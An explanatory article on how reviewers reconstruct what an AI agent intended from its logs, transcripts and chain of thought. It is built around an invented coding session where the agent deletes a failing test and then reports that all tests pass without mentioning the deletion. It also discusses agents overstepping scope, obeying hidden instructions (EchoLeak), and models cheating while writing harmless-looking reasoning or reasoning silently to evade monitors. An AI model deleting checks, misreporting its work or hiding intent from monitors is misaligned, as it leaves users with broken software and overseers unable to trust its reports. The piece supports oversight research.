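# Reconstructing intent from the action logs of AI agents after a session

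## What a reviewer has after an agent session, and what has to be worked out

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files or sends email, reads the results, and then chooses its next action. Reconstructing intent from an agent's logs means working out, after the agent has finished, whether it did what its user wanted and what it was trying to achieve. Programmers do this informally whenever they review a coding agent's changes to a program. In 2026 investigators had to do it at scale, after incidents such as the one involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists that incident among the signs of growing risk.

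### The records

A session is one run of an agent, from the user's request to its last action. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email, together with the result that comes back. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had opted into logging. These sessions contained 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or nearly nine calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system and can do almost anything the user's account can do.

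The action log contains only these tool calls and their results. The transcript, which some engineers call a "trace" or "trajectory", also includes the instructions and the messages between user and agent. If the system keeps the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, the transcript includes that too.

Reasoning text is often missing. Only about 6,600 of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected include any. Where it exists, a reviewer (the person or AI model that examines a session after it has ended) may have only a summary that the model's provider chose to release. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared the disk before and after each action to see what traces the assistant left. They found that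 whether the full reasoning is saved to disk depends on the model behind the assistant. The companies behind Claude and Gemini, for instance, return summaries instead of the verbatim text.

OpenClaw writes each transcript entry as one line of a text file. The entry for a tool call gives the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The entry for the result repeats the identifier, so a reviewer can match it to the call, and adds the output, a timestamp and an error flag. Results of shell commands may also include an exit code, where 0 normally means the command ended without an error.

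### An example

In an invented session, a user writes to a coding agent: "Get the test suite passing so we can release today." The test suite is a set of 412 small programs, called tests, that check whether the main program behaves as it should, and 3 of them fail. Over 38 tool calls, the agent repairs two of the failing tests. It deletes the third after reading a comment in the code marking it as obsolete. Then it reports that all tests pass.

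Here are a few entries from the transcript, slightly tidied:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Tool call 30 | read the file `test_old_export.py` |
| Result 30 | the text of the file, with one test and the comment "obsolete, old export format"; no error |
| Reasoning | "The comment marks this test as obsolete, so it can be removed." |
| Tool call 31 | shell command: `rm test_old_export.py` |
| Result 31 | no output; exit code 0 |
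| Tool call 38 | shell command: run all tests |
| Result 38 | "411 passed"; exit code 0 |

The action log holds the same entries without the reasoning. The user probably saw even less. Gruber and Hilgert found that, with some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user, without the reasoning or the tool calls. A user in that position would have read "all tests pass" and released the program.

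*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives almost the same case, an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug, as its example of the shortcuts it measures. Such behavior may be uncommon in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 coding steps by four agents for signs of tampering. It found no added markers for skipping a test, and no case in which the agent's version passed while the original tests failed.

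### What the user wanted, what the agent did, and why

A reviewer of this session has to establish the user's intent, what the agent did, and the agent's aim. The user's intent is what the user wanted done, including unstated limits. The agent's aim is what it was trying to achieve when it acted, as far as its behaviour and internal workings show. Describing an agent's aim need not imply that it has a human-like mind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly sorts agent failures into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution to generate hypotheses about an incident, without claiming that the agent has mental states like a person's.

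The log is at its best on what the agent did. Assuming that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it, it fixes these facts:

- The user asked for a passing test suite and gave a reason, the release. The request did not mention deleting tests.
- The agent opened the file with the comment before it deleted the file.
- The deletion succeeded, and the final run covered 411 tests where there had been 412.
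- The agent's closing message was literally true of the tests that remained.

The log doesn't show whether the user would have agreed to the deletion. Someone in a hurry to release might be glad to lose a dead test but furious to lose one that guards a feature customers still use. The log includes the comment's wording, but the comment could be years out of date. The agent read the comment before deleting the test, but this doesn't establish that the comment influenced the deletion, because an agent already set on removing the test could have read the same file along the way. The log also doesn't show why the closing message left out the deletion.

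The reviewer can fill some of these gaps by asking the user or checking the project's version history, which may show who wrote the comment and when. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a related distinction between the transcript and the outcome, which is the state of the world after the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the test-suite case, the outcome is a program whose export feature may or may not work, and no remaining test checks it.

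In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions, which are what a programmer explicitly asks for, from intentions, which are what the programmer actually wants. They leave out preferences and values because chat logs cannot reliably support a judgement on them. The logs may also contain little evidence of intentions. If an agent asked "may I delete this test?", the transcript would include the user's answer, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification.

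Gruber and Hilgert ask the reviewer to place each action in one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived by interpreting an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. The two repairs are easy to place. The deletion could fall under interpretation or the agent's own initiative, depending on how broadly the reviewer reads "get the test suite passing".

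### How a session can go wrong

At least five explanations fit the deletion. They differ in where the fault lies, but the tool calls could be identical under all of them.

The agent may have misunderstood the request, taking it to mean "make the failures go away" when the user meant "make the program fit to release". If so, the agent did what it was trying to do. Tang and colleagues have the best figures on how common this is. In 20,574 real coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which the programmer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the programmer had left a consequential gap in the request. (An episode can fall under more than one category.) For example, one agent was asked for pagination and built a page that scrolls forever, but the programmer wanted numbered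 pages. The method misses anything the programmer never complained about, which could easily include a quietly deleted test.

In an honest error, by contrast, the agent reads the request correctly and works towards it but gets something wrong, such as by believing an outdated comment. Coding agents are prone to this because they rely on their own checks. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely above the 50.4% rate for all stages. One explanation, from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), is that agents test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for, and take a passing run as proof that the request is complete. An agent can therefore truthfully report that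 all tests pass, with no wish to mislead, when it hasn't met the user's goal.

An agent can also overreach, which means acting beyond the scope the user intended or allowed. Even if the comment was right and the test was dead, the user might still want to decide which tests to drop. The agent would then have understood the goal and served it competently, but made a decision that belonged to the user. Tang and colleagues found self-initiated overreach in 10.20% of episodes, and 39.29% of those also involved a misreading, so the two can be hard to separate in practice. They count breaches of an explicit constraint separately, and these are the largest group, at 38.33%. If the user had written "don't touch the tests", the deletion would belong in that group, and the reviewer's job would be much easier.

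The agent may also have been following someone else's instruction. Agents read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and some of these contain commands, whether planted deliberately or not. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from the public record whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The code comment in the test-suite case is a milder example of the same problem. The user may never have seen it, and the tool calls would look the same if an intruder had planted it to get rid of a security check.

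The most serious possibility is deception, in which the agent reports its work in a way meant to mislead the user. On this reading, the agent had no good grounds to think the test was dead, used the comment as an excuse, and left the deletion out of its message so that the user would not object. A misleading report alone is weak evidence of deception. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 22.58% of episodes, mostly premature claims of success. The log did not reveal the cause in about 48% of those episodes, compared with 26.85% of all episodes.

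A session can also turn out well when the agent acted for a bad reason. If the agent deleted the test merely to get a clean result, and the test happened to be obsolete, the user has a working program, and a reviewer who looks only at the outcome would pass the session. But the same agent might later delete a test that matters, so it is worth establishing the agent's aim even when no harm was done.

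### Review and live monitoring

Reviewing a finished session differs from monitoring a running one, although both may use the same records. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the purpose of live monitoring as letting responders intervene before an incident escalates. In the test-suite case, a monitor would have to judge tool call 31 immediately, before the agent has written its closing message, and could hold the deletion until the user approves it.

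A reviewer cannot stop anything, but can examine the whole session and its outcome, and has time to make enquiries. However, the reviewer depends on what the system kept. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can later add a field the system never captured. They therefore allow three verdicts when a reviewer checks a session against a rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. Suppose the user's company requires a person to approve the removal of any test. If the system does not record approvals, the verdict is undecidable, however many other events it logs.

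### Three views and five questions

Views differ on what a reviewer needs to establish an agent's intent. Some hold that a full and trustworthy record of actions is enough, because the reviewer can compare what the agent did with what the user allowed. Others think that actions alone leave the agent's reasons too uncertain, and that the reviewer must also read the chain of thought. The most sceptical view is that a reviewer cannot establish intent from any log without experiments on the model. The main experiment is resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often with edited text, to see whether it acts differently. In the test-suite case, the reviewer would remove the comment and see whether the agent still deletes the test.

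Five questions divide these views:

- Does the log show what the user wanted, when the request was a single sentence?
- Does it show what caused each action, or only what came before it?
- Is the record complete and true?
- Does the written reasoning give the model's real reasons?
- What does it cost to review sessions, and how reliable are the reviewers?

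## The view that a full record of actions is enough

Auditors and courts judge conduct without access to anyone's mind. An auditor checking a company's accounts works from ledgers, invoices and contracts. A court deciding whether a debtor gave away a house to keep it from creditors works largely from deeds, dates and prices. People who think an action log is enough want to judge AI agents the same way, by recording every tool call, protecting the record, and comparing what the agent did with what its user or their employer permitted. An agent's reviewer can even have a fuller record than an auditor does, because software can capture each command and its result word for word, while company books contain what a clerk chose to enter.

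Nian and colleagues set out a detailed version of this view. They want an audit to establish whether a system complied with its rules and which component was responsible, but they don't promise that it will recover the agent's aim. On this view, a reviewer often doesn't need to know the aim, and can otherwise infer it from circumstances, as a court would.

### Vouching, tracing and custody

Vouching means checking an entry in the accounts against the document behind it, such as an invoice or a delivery note, to catch entries that no document supports. Tracing starts from the document instead and follows it to the accounts, which catches transactions missing from them. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in effect requires vouching, since auditors should select entries from the general ledger and examine the support for them.

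A reviewer who only checks the agent's claims against its log would pass the test-suite session, because the closing message, "all tests pass", matches result 38, which reads "411 passed". A reviewer who works in the other direction, tracing the 412 original tests forward to the final run, would find that one is missing.

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, from collection to presentation, and what they did with it. For an agent's log, the reviewer needs to know where the log was stored and who could write to it, including the agent. The PCAOB notes that financial audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in it. The international standard, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to investigate further when something leads them to believe that a record may not be authentic.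 Agent logs could in principle be checked more thoroughly, since tamper-evident logging lets software check every entry for later changes.

### Telling fraud from error

Both standards distinguish fraud from error by whether the act behind a false figure was intentional. The IAASB, whose revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, adds that fraud involves deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Roughly the same distinction separates an agent that believed an outdated comment from one that used the comment as an excuse.

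Neither standard requires auditors to distinguish intentional from unintentional misstatements with confidence, or allows them to decide whether fraud has legally occurred. The PCAOB notes that intent is often hard to determine, particularly in accounting estimates, and that an audit is "not designed to determine intent". A missing contract may be a sign of fraud, or someone may have misfiled it. Auditors still have to look for material misstatements, whether intentional or not.

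This weakens the precedent a little, because auditors can do useful work from records without determining intent, so their success doesn't show that records are enough to determine it.

Auditors can narrow the question, though, and some of their methods would carry over to agents. One is to compare last year's estimates with what actually happened, to see whether management tends to err in one direction. One optimistic estimate means little, but if the errors nearly always overstate profits, the auditor has to consider whether fraud is a risk. A reviewer could likewise collect the sessions in which the same agent met a failing test it couldn't easily repair. If its mistakes about which tests are obsolete nearly always produce a clean run, that is evidence of bias that no single session could provide. It isn't yet evidence of deception, because training could produce the same bias in an agent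 that doesn't aim to mislead anyone.

Another method is to ask what an unusual transaction was for. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor reads the underlying documents, checks whether the terms fit the explanation, and finds out whether anyone with authority approved the transaction. In the test-suite session, the reviewer would read the comment, look for an export feature still in use, and ask who had approved the deletion.

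Intent also affects how much an auditor trusts everything else. The IAASB ordinarily treats even a small fraud by senior management as important, because it may cast doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. Similarly, if the agent deleted the test in bad faith, the reviewer should recheck the two repairs that seemed sound.

### Badges of fraud

Courts, unlike auditors, sometimes have to decide what a person intended. Under the *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act*, a model law for US states, a creditor can have a court undo a transfer that the debtor made "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Debtors seldom admit to this. The Act therefore lists eleven facts that a court may consider, most of them long known to lawyers as "badges of fraud":

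- The debtor transferred the property to an insider, such as a relative or a company director.
- The debtor kept possession or control of it afterwards.
- The debtor concealed the transfer.
- A creditor had already sued or threatened to sue.
- The transfer covered substantially all the debtor's assets.
- The debtor absconded.
- The debtor removed or hid assets.
- The debtor received much less than the property was worth.
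- The debtor was insolvent, or became so soon afterwards.
- The transfer came shortly before or after the debtor took on a substantial debt.
- The debtor transferred the essential assets of a business to a lienholder, who passed them to an insider of the debtor.

The list isn't exhaustive, and under the official comments to the *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act*, courts should also weigh signs of innocence. In *Lumpkins v. McPhee* (1955), a daughter had transferred all her assets to her mother. Both the size of the transfer and the family tie suggested fraud, but the court let the transfer stand because the mother had paid full value and the daughter had given up possession.

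A single badge of fraud doesn't prove intent. McLane Middleton's *May I See Your Badge(s)?*, a law firm's guide to the case law, quotes a ruling that one badge may raise "mere suspicion" while several together can be conclusive, unless there is clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. Even when several are present, the court may infer intent but doesn't have to. The creditor only has to show that intent is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

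Four of the badges go back to *Twyne's Case* of 1601, in which Lord Coke drew up the classic list. Coke also considered a deed suspicious if it declared that the parties had made it "honestly, truly, and bona fide". Courts no longer treat such declarations as significant evidence of fraud. An agent's assurance that it has done the job properly should probably also be treated as weak evidence in either direction.

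A reviewer could draw up similar badges for agents. In the test-suite session, the agent left the deletion out of its report, and the deletion produced exactly the result the user had asked for. But the agent also read the file before deleting it, found a stated reason there, and repaired the other two tests. A court that weighed these facts as it weighs a debtor's conduct would probably be left with only a suspicion.

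The analogy is imperfect, however, because the badges work by drawing on what courts already know about debtors. People facing ruin want to keep their property, and a familiar way to do so is to give it to a relative and continue living in it. Reviewers have no comparable experience with agents, whose habits can differ from one model to the next and may not resemble anything a person would do for the same reason. Even courts don't rely on the documents alone, since they can also question the debtor under oath and hear other witnesses.

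A court can also undo a transfer without proof that the debtor intended to cheat. It can do so if the debtor received too little for the transfer and was left with too few assets for the business, or with debts that the debtor should have known were unpayable. Those who would judge agents by their logs can cite this as a model for writing rules that don't depend on intent where intent is too hard to prove.

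### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Nian and colleagues ask what a record must contain for a reviewer to defend a verdict based on it. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under review, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part has its own condition, and a system can meet any four of these conditions without meeting the fifth.

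**Action recoverability** means that a reviewer can reconstruct the actions that matter from the record. Nian and colleagues measure it with two numbers, because a log can include every action but lack the details needed to reconstruct them. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. Suppose a log kept the tool name and time of all 38 calls in the test-suite session but dropped the arguments and results. Coverage would be 38/38, or 1. If reconstructing a call takes all four fields, fidelity would be 2/4, or 0.5, and tool call 31 would appear only as "shell command" and a time.

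**Lifecycle coverage** concerns the phases of a session, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first version. If the log shows only the email that went out, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent worked around a block or was never blocked. In the test-suite session, the agent might have tried several times to repair the third test and deleted it only when the repairs failed, or it might have read the comment and deleted the test at once. A log that kept only successful steps would look the same in both cases. Nian and colleagues also measure how much is missing, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand. They leave open how to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

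**Policy checkability** means that the record is enough to decide mechanically whether the agent followed a rule. The measure is the share of rules that the reviewer can decide. Suppose the user's company has three rules: run the tests before finishing, don't contact outside servers, and get a person's approval before removing a test. If the record has full commands and results but no approvals, the score is 2/3, because the reviewer can't decide the approval rule, which matters most here.

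**Responsibility attribution** means tracing an action back through everyone and everything that passed it on, for instance from an outside service to a tool, an add-on, the agent and finally the user. Logs often record only the last link. If the coding agent had handed the third test to a second agent, the log might show that the second agent ran the deletion but not who asked for it. A chain also fits the test-suite case poorly, because whoever wrote the "obsolete" comment gave no order and delegated nothing, yet may have influenced the deletion more than the user did. For outcomes with several contributors, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph of which component's output influenced which action. Someone still has to establish those influences, which is what provenance graphs are for.

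**Evidence integrity** is the protection of the record against later changes. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0, for a log that anyone with access can silently edit, to 3, for entries with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. The other four conditions depend on it.

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three sets of measurements. In the first, a scanning tool found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat these flaws as a sign that the projects would also fail the stricter demands of an audit. The count should be read with some caution, because only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned the assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false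 positives.

The second set is the most useful for this view, because it bears on how much recording slows an agent down. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. So a record that meets four of the conditions adds little delay, at least while the session is running. Aegis does not meet the condition of responsibility attribution, because it records which component acted but not the whole chain behind it.

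The third set covers cases in which the log is missing. The method hides a statistical signal in the words each agent generates, so a reviewer with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the experimenters removed every agent identifier, its accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%, while other methods reached at most about 4%. Even when its attributions are correct, the method can't show whether an agent followed a rule.

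All three tools come from the same research group, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet run a complete audit on any deployed system. They also offer no guidance on what score is high enough.

The conditions apply to actions, approvals and handovers, and don't require a record of the agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues, whose framework for investigating agent incidents covers much the same records, would keep the reasoning too. They write that a model's responses and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause they consider: faults in the system, problems in its surroundings, and errors by the agent itself. They say the same of reasoning traces.

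### Legal duties and a proposed format

The EU AI Act's logging requirements are law but don't yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt for no retention at all.

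The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed it. According to the trade federation Leaseurope, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone group includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An ordinary coding agent would normally fall outside both groups, so Article 12 would not have required a log of the test-suite session.

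Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format. Sharif (2026) proposed one in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which was due to lapse on 29 September 2026 unless renewed. Every entry would have eleven mandatory fields. Nine record the entry's identifier, the agent, its version, the session, the time, the type of action, its details, its outcome and how thoroughly the agent's identity had been verified. The other two link the entry to the one before it. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to other agents, escalations to a person, errors, and events such as the start of a session.

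To protect privacy, the format leaves out most of the content. It replaces a tool call's arguments and results with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash and confirm a match, but nobody can read the data back from the hash. The entry for tool call 31 would contain the name of the shell tool, 64-character hashes and the outcome "success". A reviewer who already suspected `rm test_old_export.py` could hash that command and compare, but without a specific suspicion would learn only that some command had run. The user's request would also be stored as a hash, as would the agent's reasoning if it was included at all. Sharif puts any raw data in a separate system, linked by the entry's identifier. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the trail has good coverage and strong integrity, but its fidelity is low unless the separate system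 also survives.

In Sharif's worked example, an agent transferring £500 screens the payment against a sanctions list, then logs a decision to approve it. The log entry includes a confidence of 0.97, the number of alternatives considered (two) and a reference to the company's payment policy. Sharif doesn't specify how to calculate the confidence or count the alternatives. If the agent supplies these figures, they are claims about its own thinking that the reviewer can't check from the log. The policy reference is more useful, because the reviewer can look up the policy and see whether the payment met it.

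### Compliance and what the user wanted

An agent can comply with every rule and still not do what its user wanted. If the user's company has no rule about deleting tests, the test-suite session is compliant, even if customers lose the export feature the next day. The same session is a violation if the company requires approval and nobody gave it, even if the test was obsolete and the user is glad it's gone. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that a machine can check. They leave open how to decide broader rules, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, and a rule that the agent must do what the user meant is even broader than that.

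The complaints that Tang and colleagues collected from real coding sessions give a rough idea of what a record of actions leaves out. The largest group was breaches of an explicit constraint, and a reviewer with the log and the constraint could settle many of these. Whether an agent misread a request or overreached depends more on what the programmer had in mind. Checking logs against rules would probably resolve a large minority of the complaints and work poorly for much of the rest.

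Proponents reply that an auditor can defend a judgment about compliance more easily than one about what the user wanted. Two reviewers with the same log and the same rule should reach the same verdict, and can show a third person how they reached it. After a bad outcome, a user may sincerely remember wanting something narrower than they asked for, and after a good one may not mind that the agent went too far. Nian and colleagues also cite work by Li and Zhao that attributes the harm agents do to the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. If that is right, a reviewer can measure the gap without knowing what the agent was thinking, as long as someone recorded what the user granted, for example in a mandate written in advance.

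This is a good answer for cases like Sharif's payment agent, where a written policy exists before the first transfer and a regulator may later ask whether the agent followed it. It is much weaker for the programmer in a hurry to release. The company can add a rule about deleting tests after the export feature has broken, but at the time the agent had only a one-sentence instruction, and it complied with the wording of that instruction.

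## The view that the agent's written reasoning must be read

People who hold the second view agree that a good action log establishes what the agent did, but they doubt that it can show why. They argue that the agent's chain of thought usually shows the reason.

In the test-suite session, the agent wrote one sentence of reasoning before it deleted the third test. Suppose it had written more. Here are two invented versions, each followed by the same command, `rm test_old_export.py`:

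- Version A: "The comment marks this test as obsolete because it covers the old export format. The release doesn't need it. Remove the file and run everything again."
- Version B: "I can't see why this one fails. They just want a clean run. The comment says obsolete, which will do as an excuse. Remove it and don't bring it up."

The action log, including the closing message, would be identical in both cases. Version A suggests an honest error if the comment was out of date, or overreach if the user wanted to make that decision. Version B suggests deception, because the agent planned not to mention the deletion. Neither version shows whether the user would have minded. The chain of thought is evidence of the agent's aim, and of the user's intent only as the agent understood it.

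The best-known statement of this view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The paper reports that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second phrase shows that the agent was following instructions from a web page rather than from the user, which a record of the payment might not show.

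Reasoning can also reveal less obvious departures from a request. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 sessions in which agents shopped for a user. Software could extract from the action log which products an agent had looked at and where it had stopped searching. But a researcher had to read the agent's stated reasoning to judge why it had stopped there, or whether it had added a priority that the user never mentioned.

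### The argument from necessity

An agent might not write its reasons down. Korbak and colleagues respond that the models' architecture forces it to write something down on hard tasks.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, but a result computed near the top can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back on the next pass. A chain of steps too long for one pass must therefore run through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

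This shows only that the information is somewhere in the text, possibly in a form nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues therefore add a second premise, that models learn language from human writing and so by default use words roughly as people do. They also expect the most serious misbehaviour, such as covert sabotage, to need a lot of planning. If all of this holds, an agent can't carry out such a plan without leaving readable traces of it.

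They distinguish this necessity from propensity, which is a model's habit of thinking aloud even when it doesn't need to. Propensity is useful to a reviewer but less dependable, since a model could lose the habit. A reviewer of the deletion in the test-suite session would have to rely on propensity, because deciding to remove one file takes very little reasoning, and an agent could do it for the motive in version B without writing a word. The user could rely much more on the argument from necessity if an agent had planned a cover-up over many steps.

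METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue, and using the clue stood in for the kind of reasoning a reviewer would want to detect. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to too complex for the models to work out without writing. In 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

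METR then gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified 99% when the clue was trivial, even though models often failed to mention such clues. So reasoning can reveal an important influence without mentioning it.

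The results are strong, but they come from maths problems and 2025 models, under prompts METR designed to make the models use the clues. METR also didn't test a detector that had no access to the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

The argument also has a gap, because a task may require written reasoning without requiring the agent to write anything incriminating. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026) compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter can still use the notebook for train schedules, as long as it never mentions the revolution.

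Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a competition maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps, and measures difficulty by the time a person would need. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, gives AISI's figure as 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the new figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in the model's training data. By December the estimate had risen to about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

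*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how OpenAI builds its models and concludes that the trend will continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The argument from necessity still holds for long enough chains of reasoning, but it covers fewer tasks with each generation of models, and it probably never covered most decisions in an ordinary coding session.

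### Conditions on trusting the reasoning

People who hold this view stress above all that the developer must not have trained the reasoning to look good. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final results. If the reward ignores the chain of thought, the reasoning only has to help the model reach the result, and it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its messages to users. A reviewer might therefore trust the reasoning more than the closing message, which the agent wrote for the user.

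Suppose a developer instead penalised the agent in training whenever it wrote something like version B. The agent might stop deleting tests for bad reasons, or it might keep deleting them and write version A. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that found the second outcome. Models penalised for bad reasoning kept cheating while writing harmless-looking text.

Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure can also be indirect. If people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, they may give higher ratings when the reasoning reads well. Training the model to give final answers that people like can also affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both.

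A reviewer outside the company can't check any of this and has to rely on what the developer discloses. For a risk assessment in early 2026, METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) relays statements that these companies did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. The statements don't rule out that training had this effect by accident, and they don't cover models released since.

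However, the rule against training on the reasoning may be too broad. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carried information about their output, without a monitor or labels marking reasoning as good or bad. This made the models easier to monitor, including three whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It isn't yet clear how well the gains last through further training.

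*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five linked conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect what the model computed. A monitor must also be able to catch harmful behaviour from it, and it must show something that the actions alone don't.

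### Reviewing with and without the reasoning

OpenAI has the most systematic evidence on that last condition. In its tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. One monitor is given only the reasoning, another only the actions and final outputs, and a third everything. OpenAI then compares their answers with the known facts.

The questions are of three kinds. The first is whether a change the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the model's answer. The second is which steps the model took to solve a problem. The third is about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The first kind is closest to the test-suite case, where the reviewer wants to know whether the comment influenced the deletion.

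The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning scored substantially higher than monitors that saw only actions, and generally scored higher still when the reasoning was longer.

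This advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor could read its reasoning and higher when the monitor saw only its actions. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. Some of the rise came from Astra hiding misconduct more clumsily. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often for this reason.

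Another of OpenAI's findings closely resembles versions A and B. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often presented the same kind of workaround as normal code organisation. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer who relied on the wording would probably judge Astra more leniently for similar conduct.

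Other comparisons favour reading the reasoning, though they are narrower. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading the reasoning helped when an agent stated a hidden side task there but showed no sign of it in its tool calls. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found much lower scores for actions-only monitoring in small research models. In several examples, the reasoning made a link to a hint explicit, but the final answer left it out.

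In that last study and some of OpenAI's tests, though, the "action" was a short answer to a question. A monitor with one answer has far less evidence than a reviewer with 38 tool calls and their results, so these comparisons may exaggerate what the reasoning adds to the review of an agent session.

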